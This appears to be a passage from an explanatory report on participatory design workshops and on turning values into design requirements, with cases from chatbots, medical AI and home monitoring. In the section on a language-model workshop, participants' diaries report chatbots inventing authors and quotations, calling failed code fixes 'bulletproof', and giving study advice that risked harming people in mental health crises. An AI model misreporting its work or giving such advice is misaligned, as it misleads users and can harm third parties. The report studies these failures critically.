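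It is hard to say how much the making itself contributes. Sleeswijk Visser and colleagues found that analysing the pictures alone gave poor results, because most of the information was in the stories people told about them. TH Köln's *Design Methodology* describes a class in which groups were told to present their "value sketches" without explanation but could hardly resist explaining them. So the collage may work mainly by getting people to talk, and a patient interviewer with a few photographs might do nearly as well. The Delft researchers based their view on long experience and did not compare the collages with interviews of similar men.

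The claim about latent needs is harder to check than the one about tacit knowledge. The man with the five-day beard recognised his habit once he had written it down. But if a researcher concludes from a Martian razor that a participant has a need he doesn't know about, the participant can't easily confirm or deny it.

### Discussing tensions

When people compare what they have made, they find out where they disagree. The organisers want to know which values conflict and which ones people would give up to keep others.

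Role play can bring out what people value by having them argue from more than one position. In a study of a phone app for monitoring teenagers, participants first imagined being a parent who used the app, then a parent whose child had a friend whose parents used it. A mother who would happily track her own son may feel differently about another family's app recording where he goes. But participants are still guessing how another parent would feel, so role play can't replace asking the people it represents.

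The format of a workshop can make it easier for groups to avoid conflict, as they often do. In the household sound workshop, each person spoke for up to five minutes without interruption. This protected quieter participants and showed that four people wanted complete silence when relaxing, while eight preferred some background sound. But participants had little occasion to argue about what should happen if two people with different preferences lived next door to each other.

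Facilitators can describe two opposing views and ask people which is closer to their own, so that nobody has to be the first to take the unpopular side. They can also give the group a place to record its conflicts. *Developing an AI Concept Envisioning Toolkit to Support Reflective Juxtaposition of Values* (Sinlapanuntakul, Moon and Kawada, 2026) describes a kit for thinking up AI products that includes a "Value–Tension Map" and cards that set values beside possible harms.

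A discussion can also become more personal than anyone intended. In the study of secure buildings, one man said how happy he was to be admitted to the world of fathers. A woman responded by describing her difficulty in having children, and then a third participant, who was pregnant, felt she had to tell her story too. The facilitator thanked them for their courage, said the exercise clearly brought out interesting stories, and moved on to the next task. Sleeswijk Visser and colleagues advise having one researcher run the session and another listen, because the person who will lead the analysis can't do both properly. They also leave the cameras running at the end, because people often say useful things once they think the session is over.

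### A workshop about language models

In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) used most of these techniques to study large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers usually try to build values into a model while training it. Arzberger and colleagues wanted to know how users would like to influence a model's behaviour while using it, and chose participants who use such models as research assistants.

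The organisers recruited 12 researchers through their own academic networks, from fields including machine learning, design, communication studies and the humanities. They formed four groups of three, putting people from similar fields together. One group met in person and three met online, each for about three hours.

Two weeks before the workshop, participants began a "misalignment diary" of moments when a model's response "didn't quite fit the situation". They recorded what they had been trying to do, what went wrong, what they did about it and how it ended. Some entries were about plain errors, such as invented authors and false quotations. Others were about the model's manner, such as one participant's complaint that ChatGPT had described its code fixes as "bulletproofs" when they didn't work. Another participant had asked for publications on movements against slavery and got mostly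 American material.

The most disturbing entry came from P7, a participant who had asked the model for advice on designing a study and on what to do if people became distressed. The model suggested that leaving out people in the middle of a mental health crisis would make the study untrue to the "lived experience approach". Advice like this could have harmed people who would never use the model, and P7 would probably not have mentioned it if asked a general question about what they valued in a chatbot.

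In the first half of the workshop, each person presented two diary entries. They then worked out what had happened, why it mattered and what value was at stake. The organisers deliberately gave them no list of values, and encouraged them to stay close to the situation and avoid grand terms like "fairness". The group sorted the problems into clusters and chose one to work on.

In the second half, the group turned its problem into a goal by completing a sentence about the kind of model it wanted. P7's group wanted one that would let them "work with vulnerable groups carefully and responsibly". Each person then picked two or three images to show what working with such a model would feel like. P7 chose goat herding because goats are less obedient than sheep and a few wander off for no clear reason. P7 explained that light guidance is sometimes enough, but at other times an expert has to step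 in, and the effort is often not worth it. P7 would have liked clearer signals of how "rogue" the goats might be and on what terrain.

The groups drew "action words" such as "guiding" and "questioning" from these images. Finally, each person designed an interface from pictures of buttons, sliders and other controls. Participant P7's interface would show the theoretical assumptions behind the model's answers.

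Participants repeatedly brought up scientific integrity and reliability as values. They also mentioned intellectual humility, replicability, nuance and the uniqueness of their own contribution, as well as values less related to research, such as sustainability, respect and human care. Arzberger and colleagues noticed that people tended to want qualities such as transparency and consistency in the model for the sake of human values like integrity. Only one group explicitly discussed a trade-off, between reliability and sustainability.

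The remedies fell into four kinds:

- **Correcting the model.** One participant wanted sliders for weighing competing values against each other, and another wanted a button for telling the model, in ruder words, to shut up.
- **Understanding it better.** One proposal was a world map of where an answer's material came from, with a compass for pointing the model somewhere else.
- **Using it less or not at all.** One participant suggested daily limits, and another a guide in which the model would tell people when it was unlikely to be useful. P7's group regarded withdrawal as a legitimate choice when a model's behaviour conflicted with care for people.
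- **Acting together.** Ideas included a shared library of good prompts and a monument showing the environmental impact of everyone's use.

Non-use is the most interesting of these, because a company that asks its users how to improve a chatbot will seldom hear that they would rather not use it. The images probably helped people express this, since the organisers chose them to move people away from the usual idea of writing a better prompt. But the organisers had labelled the images in advance, and the groups added their own words to the labels, so it is hard to tell how much verbs like "burning" and "discarding" came from the participants.

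The workshop had other weaknesses. A diary of things that went wrong can't show how often things go right, although a few participants did report being satisfied. Asking what value was at stake also assumes that a value was at stake. An invented quotation then becomes a matter of "scientific integrity", when the participant may only have wanted a correct answer. In a group of three, one striking diary entry can shape the outcome, and the goal P7's group chose looks very close to P7's own experience.

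Arzberger and colleagues acknowledge that participants often struggled to identify the value behind an incident and to turn that value into an interface, and that several designs stayed vague. Nobody built or tested the designs. The workshop gives a detailed picture of what 12 academics cared about, but a group of nurses or teenagers might well have expressed different values.

### Workshops with the public

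The Southampton researchers and the team behind the household sound workshop both worked with people outside universities, in quite different ways.

In Southampton, eight people came to the first workshop and six to the second, among them priests, journalists, students and retirees. After completing their stories, they built 14 models of AI agents out of Lego, Play-Doh, magazine cuttings and scrap paper, and described how these agents might help or harm a community. A third workshop brought together 43 officials, AI specialists, charity workers and people from industry. In five groups, they placed the models on a timeline from 2025 to 2035 to show when they thought such agents might be possible, and discussed what it would take to build them.

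Schneiders and colleagues invited new people to each workshop. This gave them a wider range of views, but the people who had made the models were not there when the experts discussed them. The experts had a workbook based on the first two workshops, but if most of the meaning is in what people say about their models, much of it may have been lost. Schneiders and colleagues think the makers would have benefited from hearing the discussion, and want to keep the same participants throughout in future. They report what they learned about running workshops but do not list the values they found, so readers can't tell from their account whether the models revealed anything that a conversation would have missed.

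The sound workshop adapted the world café, a discussion method designed for large organisations. In the original, people sit at small café tables and discuss a question for 20 minutes. Everyone except each table's host then moves to another table, whose host passes on what the last group said. After three rounds, the whole room shares its conclusions in a "harvest". Moving between tables is supposed to spread ideas quickly and let people build on them.

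Corrigan-Kavanagh and colleagues ran their workshop on Zoom in spring 2021, during a British lockdown. They first tried it on 20 academics, one of whom complained that the conversations were "mainly exchanges of headlines". In response, the team sent out the questions in advance, added a third round and raised each person's speaking time from two minutes to five. They also kept each group together throughout so that its members could get to know each other. To make up for the lack of movement between tables, a scribe from each group reported to everyone after each round.

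Twelve people from around Guildford took part, in three groups mixed by age. They liked natural sounds and disliked sudden mechanical ones, as well as sounds that showed a lack of consideration. One person was annoyed by a neighbour's radio even when it played a song they enjoyed. Another didn't mind the blender while using it, but found it very irritating when someone else used it. Software that sorted sounds into pleasant and unpleasant by their acoustic qualities would miss this.

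All 12 participants stayed for the full two hours and twenty minutes, and all said afterwards that they had enjoyed the workshop. This is encouraging, but people can enjoy a workshop even when its organisers misunderstand them.

The Southampton workshops gave people more freedom to invent, but produced 14 objects that are difficult to compare. In the café, everyone answered the same three questions, so the researchers could count how many people wanted silence or control over the sounds around them. But people there had little chance to raise other subjects.

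### From transcripts to themes

The Guildford workshop produced 47 pages of transcript. Researchers usually analyse material like this by attaching short labels, or codes, to passages and then grouping the codes into broader themes. This is the basic procedure of thematic analysis, which has several versions.

Corrigan-Kavanagh and colleagues adapted grounded theory, a method for building an explanation from the material without a starting hypothesis. They first labelled what people said about particular sounds. Then they grouped related labels into categories such as "control" and "social significance", which covers the neighbour's radio. Finally, they related these categories to the technology people had imagined and arrived at design requirements.

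Sleeswijk Visser and colleagues work in a similar way but less formally. They write down their impressions straight after the session and transcribe the recordings. Then they surround themselves with the transcripts and collages, note whatever surprises them and move the notes around on a wall until they see patterns. In industry, each member of a team may analyse one exercise and compare findings with the rest of the team every day, so that someone who has studied the diaries can question a conclusion drawn from the collages.

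Arzberger and colleagues used reflexive thematic analysis, in which researchers treat their own point of view as part of the analysis and try to be open about it. Two of them grouped the material separately and then discussed their differences. They concentrated on the diaries, written reflections and designs, and used the transcripts only for clarification. This focus suits a workshop whose participants wrote a lot down, but it can hide how a group reached its conclusions, for example whether two people deferred to a third.

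All three teams added their own interpretation to what participants said. In Guildford, the researchers grouped the complaints about the radio and the blender under "social significance", a term participants didn't need to use themselves. Eight of the 12 participants said something that fitted the category. Arzberger and colleagues sorted their participants' ideas into four roles, called the calibrator, the sensemaker, the boundary setter and the community steward. These names make the results easier to remember, but probably also make them look tidier than they were.

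Sometimes the interpretation is more doubtful. One person in the café accepted that others might want a personal soundscape, but didn't want to spend a lifetime with "two things stuck in my ear" because of someone else's noise. The researchers used this remark to illustrate the requirement that the technology be "pro-social", meaning that it should not disturb other people or cut the listener off from them. The remark could equally be a complaint about fairness, that the person making the noise should deal with it. A designer who read it that way might try to reduce the noise at its source instead of building better earphones.

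Researchers who apply a theory too early can end up seeing only what it predicts. Sleeswijk Visser and colleagues recall a student team that spent several days analysing its material with a theory of behaviour from another course and found only examples that confirmed it. After some feedback, the students started again from what people had said and got new insights.

A common safeguard is to have two people code the same material independently and calculate how often they agree. Arzberger and colleagues chose not to, arguing that value judgements are open to more than one reading and that a single score would hide this. Their view has some merit, since two colleagues with the same training may agree and both be wrong. But without a score, readers depend more on what else the researchers disclose. Arzberger and colleagues quote participants often, and say that most of the team are White Europeans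 whose idea of values comes largely from academic work. They think this affects which values they notice and prioritise, including reliability, privacy and safety.

Researchers can also check their themes with the participants. Corrigan-Kavanagh and colleagues acknowledge that their method lacks this step and recommend adding it. In Guildford, it would have let the person who objected to earphones say which interpretation of the objection was right.

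## How is a value turned into a design requirement?

Suppose a workshop about a new hospital monitoring system concludes that patients want dignity. Engineers can't test whether a system provides dignity, so they need a requirement they can build and quickly test, such as a camera that stays off until a sensor in the bed detects a fall. Getting from dignity to that camera takes several choices, and a patient might have made them differently, perhaps deciding that dignity means having no camera at all.

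### The values hierarchy

Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, describes these choices with a three-level "values hierarchy". Values are at the top and design requirements are at the bottom. The norms between them define what respecting a value means in a particular setting.

One of his examples is housing for laying hens, from a lecture he gave that is summarised in Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018). The value is animal welfare, and two of its norms are that hens should have enough living space and that they should have laying nests. The norm about space leads to requirements that anyone can check with a tape measure, such as at least 450 square centimetres of floor per hen and a height of 40 centimetres over at least 65% of the area.

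A team can also start at the bottom and ask what each requirement is for. The 40 centimetres are meant to give the hen enough space, which she needs for her welfare. Working upwards like this can reveal the values behind an existing design even if nobody wrote them down. It is also a good way to catch mistakes. A cage that gives a hen 450 square centimetres passes the test, but that is less than three-quarters of a sheet of A4 paper, and many people would deny that it is enough living space.

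Before any of this, the team has to decide what it takes the value to mean. Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, shows how much depends on this with three conceptions of privacy, applied to a health app:

- **Privacy as secrecy.** The app should collect as little personal data as possible, store it anonymously if it can, and delete it after a while.
- **Privacy as control.** Users should decide who gets which data. The app then needs a database of their decisions and a screen where they can change their minds.
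- **Privacy as contextual integrity.** Information should go only where people find it fitting, for example to their doctor but not to their employer. The designers have to find out what those expectations are and build them in.

An app that collected a great deal of data with its users' informed consent could do well on the second conception of privacy and badly on the first. Two companies could therefore sincerely sell very different apps as "designed for privacy". Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven (2023), in *Design for values and conceptual engineering*, think people often overlook the step of choosing a conception. The Delft summary of the lecture proposes adding this step to the hierarchy as a fourth level.

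Van de Poel also suggests using the hierarchy to find out where people disagree. The mother and son with the camera may both say they value privacy, but she means that he shouldn't know who visits her, and he means that strangers shouldn't be able to hack the camera. People can also agree on a requirement for different reasons, which lets them settle it without resolving their other differences. Both might want the camera off at night, the mother because she wants to be left alone and the son because the alerts wake him up.

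### When values conflict

Sometimes two values conflict, regardless of who holds them. A lighter car uses less energy, for example, but is harder to fit with airbags and anti-lock brakes. Van de Poel lists four ways to deal with this. Designers can put both values on a common scale and look for the best total, or set a minimum for each and accept any design that meets both. They can also specify one of the values differently, or invent something that removes the conflict, such as a lighter airbag. Specifying a value differently takes the least effort and is the easiest to abuse, since a team can keep redefining "sustainable" to fit the car it already has. Van de Poel requires the new specification to be adequate, but the team itself usually judges whether it is.

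Designers need other methods when the conflict is between people. One is "value dams and flows", which Miller, Friedman and colleagues introduced in 2007 while designing a system for sharing knowledge and code inside a large software organisation. The team drops any feature that even a small share of stakeholders strongly oppose (a dam), then gives priority to remaining features that many people like (flows). Researchers have typically set the threshold for a dam at about 7 to 10% of stakeholders, but nobody has established what it should be.

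In this invented example, ten older parents and 30 adult children rate features of the camera system. The team drops any feature that at least 10% (four people) strongly object to, and prioritises any other feature that at least half (20 people) like.

| Feature (all figures invented) | Like it | Strongly object | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm after a fall | 35 | 0 | Kept, with priority |
| Light showing that the camera is on | 26 | 1 | Kept, with priority |
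| Blurred picture | 14 | 2 | Allowed, without priority |
| Sharp picture at any time | 27 | 8 | Dropped |
| Record of who visits | 24 | 5 | Dropped |

The sharp picture and the record of visitors would both have won a majority vote. The main attraction of the method is that the dam protects a minority who feel strongly.

This protection depends on who is in the sample. Suppose the five people who object to the record of visitors are all parents, and the company then surveys another 40 adult children, none of whom object. Now only five of 80 people object, or about 6%, so the record is no longer a dam, although no parent has changed their mind. Herrmann, Schmid and colleagues criticise the method in *Design Requirements for Value-Critical Systems* for adding up responses while ignoring power differences and ethically important differences between groups. A team could reduce the problem by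 applying the threshold to each group separately. Half of the parents object to the record, so it would still be a dam however many children the company surveyed.

Small samples cause a different problem, because one person's objection can be enough to block an option. The study of security for implanted heart devices, in which patients saw a model of a tattooed password, used dams and flows with only 13 patients. Each patient was nearly 8% of the sample, so one objection would block an option under a 7% threshold but not under a 10% one.

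Even so, the method suited the problem. In *Patients, Pacemakers, and Implantable Defibrillators*, Denning, Borning and colleagues (2010) say they included the tattoo because people at security conferences kept suggesting it. A bracelet can get lost in an accident, leaving an ambulance crew unable to access the device. The researchers expected patients to dislike the tattoo, partly because prisoners in concentration camps were tattooed. Patients did raise unwanted historical associations, along with safety and self-image, and they found some technically workable systems undesirable. Since no single system had to suit everyone, the researchers looked for a set of systems that would together appeal to most participants. They acknowledge that offering several would complicate use, regulation and costs.

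In these studies the researchers applied the thresholds themselves. *The Value-Sensitive Conversational Agent Co-Design Framework* (2023) proposes that developers and stakeholders do it together. The developers write draft requirements, and the whole group discusses and revises them until it agrees which ones can "pass the dam". This lets people change an idea that would otherwise be rejected. The parents, for instance, might accept a record saying only that someone had visited. But it is easier to tick "strongly object" on a form than to keep objecting while everyone else waits to move on.

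### Keeping a record

People forget why they wrote a requirement. An engineer who finds that the light on the camera drains the battery may remove the light without knowing that it was there to show the mother when her son was watching.

A voluntary international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000, is meant to prevent this. IEEE, a professional association of engineers, published it in 2021 as IEEE 7000. ISO and the IEC, its counterpart for electrical standards, then adopted it through a fast-track procedure, and it came out under its present number in November 2022.

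According to ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), an organisation elicits ethical values from selected stakeholders and decides on their priority. It then traces the values through its description of how the system will operate, its ethical requirements and a design stage based on risks. For the camera, an invented record might look like this:

1. Value: the mother's privacy.
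2. How the system operates: she can always tell whether someone is watching.
3. Requirement: a light comes on within one second of anyone opening the picture.
4. Risk: the light fails and the camera goes on working.
5. Design decision: the camera can't send a picture unless the light has power.

The engineer with the battery problem can trace the reasoning from the light back to the mother, and look for a light that uses less power. Someone who cares about the mother's privacy can start with her and ask whether one light is enough.

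The ISO/IEC/IEEE standard covers the process and leaves the content to the organisation. It states that it gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms to apply values such as fairness and privacy. A company could therefore follow the standard carefully and still choose a weak definition of fairness, though it would have to write that definition down.

*HM-Req* (2026), a method for systems that monitor people, for example on a factory floor, records more of the reasoning. For each requirement, it lists the values of the people concerned, chosen from 56 listed by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, with a short statement of each person's reasons. If a worker attaches "freedom" to a requirement and a manager attaches "authority", the method calculates a score for how far apart these values are in Schwartz's scheme. A high score means that the two should talk, not that the requirement is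 unacceptable. The reasons are probably more useful than the score, because a worker who writes "freedom" may want to take breaks unobserved or to do the job in his own way, and these call for different changes to the system.

*Responsible design of an AI system for health behavior change* (Lindgren, Lindvall and Richter-Sundberg, 2025) describes how a Swedish team used a similar approach on a digital health coach called STAR-C. The team sorted arguments about the design by the values each argument promoted and by its basis, such as research, expert opinion or a participant's own experience. One question was who should own the data. People would use the coach between health check-ups ten years apart, when most of them would not be patients. The team therefore assumed that users would own the application and its data, and would decide whether to share anything with the health service.

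The experts on the project had also decided to keep companies out of the design process so that they could concentrate on non-commercial values. Lindgren and colleagues conclude that the relationship between the users and the application's developers determines which values end up in it. If a company later took over the coach, good records would show what the company was changing but wouldn't prevent the changes.

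### Writing measurable requirements in a workshop

Most of the work of turning values into design requirements takes place after the sessions with participants have ended. In *Operationalizing AI ethics in medicine*, Lopez-Ramos, Pluktaite and colleagues (2025) tried to get participants to write the requirements themselves. The 20 participants were staff of VALIDATE, a European project developing an AI system to support doctors' decisions about stroke patients. They included doctors, AI researchers, software developers and patient representatives, and worked in five mixed teams. Each team met online for two two-hour sessions.

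In the first session, people told stories about ethical problems. One clinician described a model that could find cases of cerebral palsy in infants that doctors missed. Nobody used it, because they couldn't explain its results and didn't expect it to pass medical device regulation. The clinician thought missing those cases was unethical too. The facilitators then went through the transcripts and listed the issues. In the second session, each team voted on its list and wrote requirements only for the winning issue.

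They wrote the requirements in Planguage, a notation for stating requirements in measurable form. One example is "All [development materials] are stored via [practices for privacy], with practice enabled before [date]". The project fills in the brackets, which might become patient scans, encryption and a specific date. On that date, someone can check whether the scans are encrypted.

Four teams produced drafts and the fifth produced fragments, which the facilitators then revised for the project's ethics framework. A team working on validity wrote the clearest draft, which required a certain number of patients whose doctors used the tool to have significantly less disability after 90 days than a control group. The final version, which is far more demanding than "the AI should be valid", specifies a randomised trial and adds blanks for its size, the proportion of patients who must improve and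 a deadline.

Other requirements are less specific. One item in the final framework is that the system is "not a black box" by a given time, but it doesn't say how to measure this. The published versions also still have unfilled brackets, so readers can't see how strict the project meant the requirements to be.

Participants used the word "validity" for almost anything good about an AI system. Three of the seven drafts under that heading were about explainability, transparency or fairness instead, and the final framework has no section called validity.

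Voting also left out many issues. Explainability and "epistemic authority", meaning how far doctors defer to the AI's advice, each came up 16 times in the first session, but of the two, only explainability got its own set of requirements. Lopez-Ramos and colleagues also found six issues that they could not match to the European Union's guidelines on trustworthy AI, and only one of these, validity, led to a requirement. Another of the six was time pressure, which every team had discussed. A participant recalled a bracelet for tracking patients that was abandoned because activating it took too long. A measurable requirement would have been easy to write, such as a limit on the minutes that entering data may add to a stroke patient's treatment. But each team had time for only one issue, and time pressure didn't win any team's vote.

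Participants generally liked the workshops but found Planguage harder than storytelling. Lopez-Ramos and colleagues recommend more training in Planguage. No stroke patients took part in the workshops.

### What 11 heart patients specified

For another European project, Arbelaez Ossa, Boonstra and colleagues ran a workshop in which patients did the designing (*Strategic Patient Involvement in Medical AI Co-Design*, 2026). The project is developing an AI tool to predict cardiovascular risk, which could help decide whether an emergency department patient can safely go home. Eleven people with heart failure took an online course and attended a webinar about AI. They then met for five sessions over two days and finished by designing their ideal tool in two separate groups.

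At first the participants reacted to what the researchers had already made, as patients usually do in such projects. Once they felt free to design, they went much further, and the two groups arrived at similar tools.

| Concern | Specification |
|---|---|
| The tool was for doctors | Make it for patients too |
| Test results leave out much of a person's life | Use information about the whole person |
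| A number can frighten people without helping them | Describe the risk in words, with clear next steps |
| The model sometimes has no reliable answer | Withhold the prediction in those cases |
| People differ in how much they want to know | Give explanations in layers that the patient controls |
| The prediction is about the patient's own death | Build in emotional safeguards |

In van de Poel's terms, most of these specifications are still norms. Before engineers can withhold unreliable predictions, they need a measure of reliability and a cut-off. If they set the cut-off high, the tool will make fewer bad predictions but will often give none at all. If the model were trained mainly on data from older men, it might withhold most of its predictions for younger women. That would be honest, but the women would get less help than the men. If the tool describes risk in words, someone still has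 to decide at what probability a "moderate" risk becomes a "high" one. Engineers can see from the patients' specifications which decisions need to be made, and they ought to take some of those decisions back to the patients.

The agreement between the groups suggests that the designs didn't depend on one persuasive person, but it is weaker evidence than agreement between two separate studies would be. Both groups had taken the same course, and the researchers had built the activities around the same guidelines for trustworthy AI, which may have led them to focus on reliability and explanation. The guidelines less obviously explain why both groups turned a tool for doctors into one for patients.

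Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues don't report that anyone has built these designs. When they published the study in August 2026, they wrote that the designs "will now feed back into our project". The patients pointed out that one workshop is not enough, and that funding and rules often keep patients' ideas out of the finished tool. AI makes this harder because developers make many of the decisions that shape a model while writing code, and go on making them whenever they retrain it.

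Other projects have also had trouble getting ideas from a workshop into a product. In *Patient Engagement Strategies and Challenges in Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support*, Heaney-Huls and Dullabh (2026) interviewed researchers from 12 American projects developing tools for medical decisions. The difficulties they identified included co-design feedback that didn't correspond to any change the developers could make, and too few staff to interpret it. They recommend dedicating staff from several disciplines to this work and going back to patients repeatedly. The heart-failure project will need to do both if its design is to reflect "the whole person" and not just add a few boxes to a form.

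### What gets lost

Those extra boxes illustrate the general objection that a requirement replaces a value with something easier to measure. As someone remarked at van de Poel's lecture, what is easy to measure is not necessarily what is really valuable. Herrmann and colleagues give the example of an interface that designers simplify to make it more accessible. It may score better on usability but still exclude people who depended on the information they removed. According to *An ecology of participation for fusion energy development* (2026), it may not be possible to translate every value into design features.

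Defenders of a written trail usually say that it lets people see the loss and complain about it. The stroke project is a fair test of this, because Lopez-Ramos and colleagues published the teams' drafts next to the final requirements. One team had asked for explanations in "lay language", so that anyone receiving them could protect their own interests. A nearly identical sentence in the final framework says "adequate language". A doctor could consider a paragraph of statistics adequate, but nobody would call it lay language. Readers can notice this change only because both versions were published. But when the participants had the chance to comment on a near-final draft of the study, they only expressed agreement. They may have thought the change harmless, or they may not have compared the two versions.

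A requirement can also be traceable to a value without the technology supporting that value in use. More efficient light bulbs saved less energy than expected because buyers put more lamps in more places. An engineer could have traced the bulb's wattage back to sustainability without finding a mistake. *Modeling Assumptions Clash with the Real World* (2021), which is about algorithms that assign pupils to schools, similarly argues that even when people agree on a value, it is hard to predict whether a technology that supports it in theory will do so in use.

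Somebody therefore has to check whether the finished system embeds the values its makers intended, but van de Poel writes that there are currently no good methods for doing this. He also knows of few projects that have handled several values from start to finish and then evaluated the result systematically. Herrmann and colleagues recommend measuring how the system behaves and also asking the people affected, who are in the best position to say whether it respects their values. For the hens, this would mean measuring the cage and also watching how they behave in it.

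The hierarchy also rests on the assumption that the team should build the thing in the first place. Someone at the lecture asked whether designers who care about animal welfare should be designing battery cages. Van de Poel agreed that this is an important moral question, but said his approach doesn't cover it. The heart patients raised a milder version of this question when they changed whom the tool was for. A team that had started from "help doctors decide whom to send home" and worked carefully down to the requirements would probably have built a good tool for doctors instead.

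## Do workshops help different disciplines understand each other?

Workshops seem to help people from different disciplines notice where they think differently. There is much less evidence that they then work better together, and nearly all of it comes from participants' opinions.

### How misunderstandings arise

People often use the same word to mean different things, as the teams in the European stroke project did with "validity". Laursen, Gonnerman and Crowley (2021), in *Improving philosophical dialogue interventions to better resolve problematic value pluralism*, give the example of "sustainability", which can mean that resources will last or that a natural system will keep functioning. Two colleagues can both endorse sustainability and only find out months later that they want different things. A short introduction to the terms, like the one at the Southampton workshops, doesn't help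 much with words people think they already know.

People also leave out what seems too obvious to mention. A biologist may assume that research starts from a hypothesis, while a machine-learning engineer tries dozens of models and keeps the one that predicts best. Neither is likely to bring this up, because neither knows that the other works differently. The Toolbox Dialogue Initiative, a group based at Michigan State University that runs workshops for research teams, calls this the "Problem of Unacknowledged Differences". Colleagues from different fields don't know how they differ, and they tend to assume they are more alike than they are.

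People who notice a difference between disciplines may keep quiet because they worry that others will think them troublemakers, according to Hubbs, O'Rourke and Orzack in *Responding to unacknowledged disciplinary differences with the Toolbox dialogue method*. Health professionals quoted in *Perceptions of Healthcare Professionals on Clinical Debriefing Structured by The Talk Method* thought that TALK, a structured method for clinical teams to discuss their past work, improved communication between professions. Some had similar worries, saying that not everyone felt comfortable speaking and that people could take the discussion as criticism.

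*Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows* (Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) summarises research suggesting that groups also make poor use of what they know. They tend to talk about information everyone already has and to neglect what only one member knows. Some people hold back an idea because others might judge it, some forget theirs while waiting to speak, and the group may settle on an answer too early. This is especially wasteful in a mixed team, which might include a nurse because she knows things the programmers don't.

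Teams do better when their members know who knows what, which psychologists call transactive memory. They also do better when members have similar expectations about the task and each other's roles, which is called a shared mental model. A trauma team in a hospital can work fast partly because the anaesthetist doesn't have to ask what the surgeon will do next.

### Misunderstandings in AI teams

Piorkowski, Park and colleagues (2021) used the idea of shared mental models to study AI developers in *How AI Developers Overcome Communication Challenges in a Multidisciplinary Team*. They interviewed developers and looked at documents and other material the developers had made for colleagues and clients. The developers had to do most of the explaining because the people they worked with usually didn't understand data science. They also had to win these people's trust and keep their expectations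 realistic, which can make it awkward to be frank about a model's weaknesses.

Nahar, Zhou and colleagues (2022) interviewed 45 people from 28 organisations for *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems*. They found that data scientists and software engineers had trouble mainly with requirements, training data and fitting the finished model into a product. Some problems came from a lack of knowledge, since customers who knew little about machine learning could expect more than any model could deliver. Others came from how organisations divided the work, for instance when one team depended on data that another controlled.

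Dividing up the work causes particular trouble for designers. In ordinary software, a designer can specify a screen and let the engineers decide how the program behind it works. Subramonyam, Im and colleagues (2022) interviewed 21 professionals at 14 organisations for *Solving Separation-of-Concerns Problems in Collaborative Design of Human-AI Systems through Leaky Abstractions*, and found that this arrangement works badly for AI. The user's experience depends on the data and the model's behaviour, so designers and engineers each need to know some details of the other's work. The teams that coped shared these details early, even though engineers would normally not show them to designers.

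All three studies came out before ChatGPT, when more teams trained their own single-purpose models. A team that builds on a general-purpose model may have less to say about training data, but its designers still can't tell from a specification how the model will respond to a confused or frightened user.

In September 2025, Chen and colleagues brought together 70 people, about half from machine learning and half from the social sciences, to discuss how people and AI systems could work in teams. The first half of the two-day workshop consisted of tutorials, talks and posters meant to give everyone some shared background. Participants then formed six groups with a balance of disciplines and moved between topics, each led by two experts with different backgrounds.

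The barrier participants mentioned most often was a shortage of theory about how people and AI interact. Chen and colleagues suggest this may be because existing knowledge is scattered across psychology, organisational research and computer science. The workshop produced a research agenda that draws on several of these fields, which suggests that the participants understood each other well enough to write one. But the agenda is based on notes and summaries of the discussions, which can't show whether the machine-learning researchers came to understand psychology better than they would have by reading a good review article.

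### Objects that each group can use in its own way

People from different disciplines can often cooperate without first agreeing on what everything means. Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer explained how in *Institutional Ecology, 'Translations' and Boundary Objects* (1989), a study of the early decades of a zoology museum in Berkeley, California. The museum's director wanted evidence for his theories about how environments shape species. He depended on amateur collectors who cared about preserving Californian nature, and on trappers who wanted to be paid. The trappers could contribute to his research without knowing the theory, because they only had to record on a standard form where and when they had caught each animal.

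Star and Griesemer used the term "boundary objects" for things like the forms, specimens and maps of California. Each group could use them for its own purposes, but they stayed recognisably the same as they passed between groups. The cardboard printer in the Scandinavian newspaper project played much the same role, since the computer scientists and the typographers each saw it as a different machine.

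Boundary objects usually need some explanation, and sometimes a lot. *Making tacit knowledge explicit through objects* describes a learning tool that introduced staff in various healthcare services to the theory of resilience, which was new to them. The tool combined written explanations with videos of scenarios and asked people to relate the ideas to their own work. It gave the different disciplines a shared language, but the researchers had to keep explaining what resilience was and how it related to each service.

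Boundary objects let people work together without agreeing, so they can also hide a misunderstanding. Suppose the team developing the camera for the elderly mother passes round a sketch of the son's phone, with a green tick in the corner. The engineer thinks the tick means the camera is working, while the son thinks it means his mother is all right. Both approve the sketch, and one evening the son sees a green tick while his mother is lying on the bathroom floor. A facilitator could have prevented this by asking each person what the tick meant, so a workshop needs to include conversation about its sketches.

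### Differences of vocabulary, meaning and interest

How much a conversation can achieve depends on what divides the people having it. Paul Carlile, who studied how companies develop products, distinguished three kinds of boundary between groups in *Transferring, Translating, and Transforming* (2004). He called them syntactic, semantic and pragmatic, and they are roughly differences of vocabulary, meaning and interest. All three could come up in the camera project:

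- **Vocabulary.** The engineer says that the fall detector has a high "false negative rate", and the mother's care worker doesn't know the term. The engineer can explain that the detector misses a lot of falls.
- **Meaning.** Both of them want the system to be "safe". The engineer means that strangers can't break into it, and the care worker means that somebody comes when the mother falls. They have to find out that they mean different things before they can design for both.
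- **Interest.** The care worker wants the camera to delete its recordings every night. The engineer has spent six months on software that learns from those recordings, and would have to throw it away. They may understand each other perfectly.

Carlile argues that people have a stake in what they know because they have invested in it. A change that makes sense for the project can make someone's skills or past work less valuable, which gives that person a reason to resist it that more explanation won't remove. The two sides have to negotiate, and probably both have to change what they do. A prototype can help by letting them try out alternatives and see what they would have to give up with each one.

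A difference over values can be just as hard to resolve, even when nobody has a career at stake. Laursen and colleagues describe an invented team of climate modellers who have to choose a discount rate, which sets how much less a future cost counts than the same cost today. The modellers divide a cost 50 years away by (1 + *r*)⁵⁰, where *r* is the rate, to get its present value. At 5%, a rate economists often use, a million dollars of damage in 50 years counts as about $87,000 now. At 1%, it counts as about $608,000. Two modellers who both understand discount rates can still disagree about which to use, because one who cares most about people alive today will lean towards the higher rate and one who gives priority to future generations will want the lower one.

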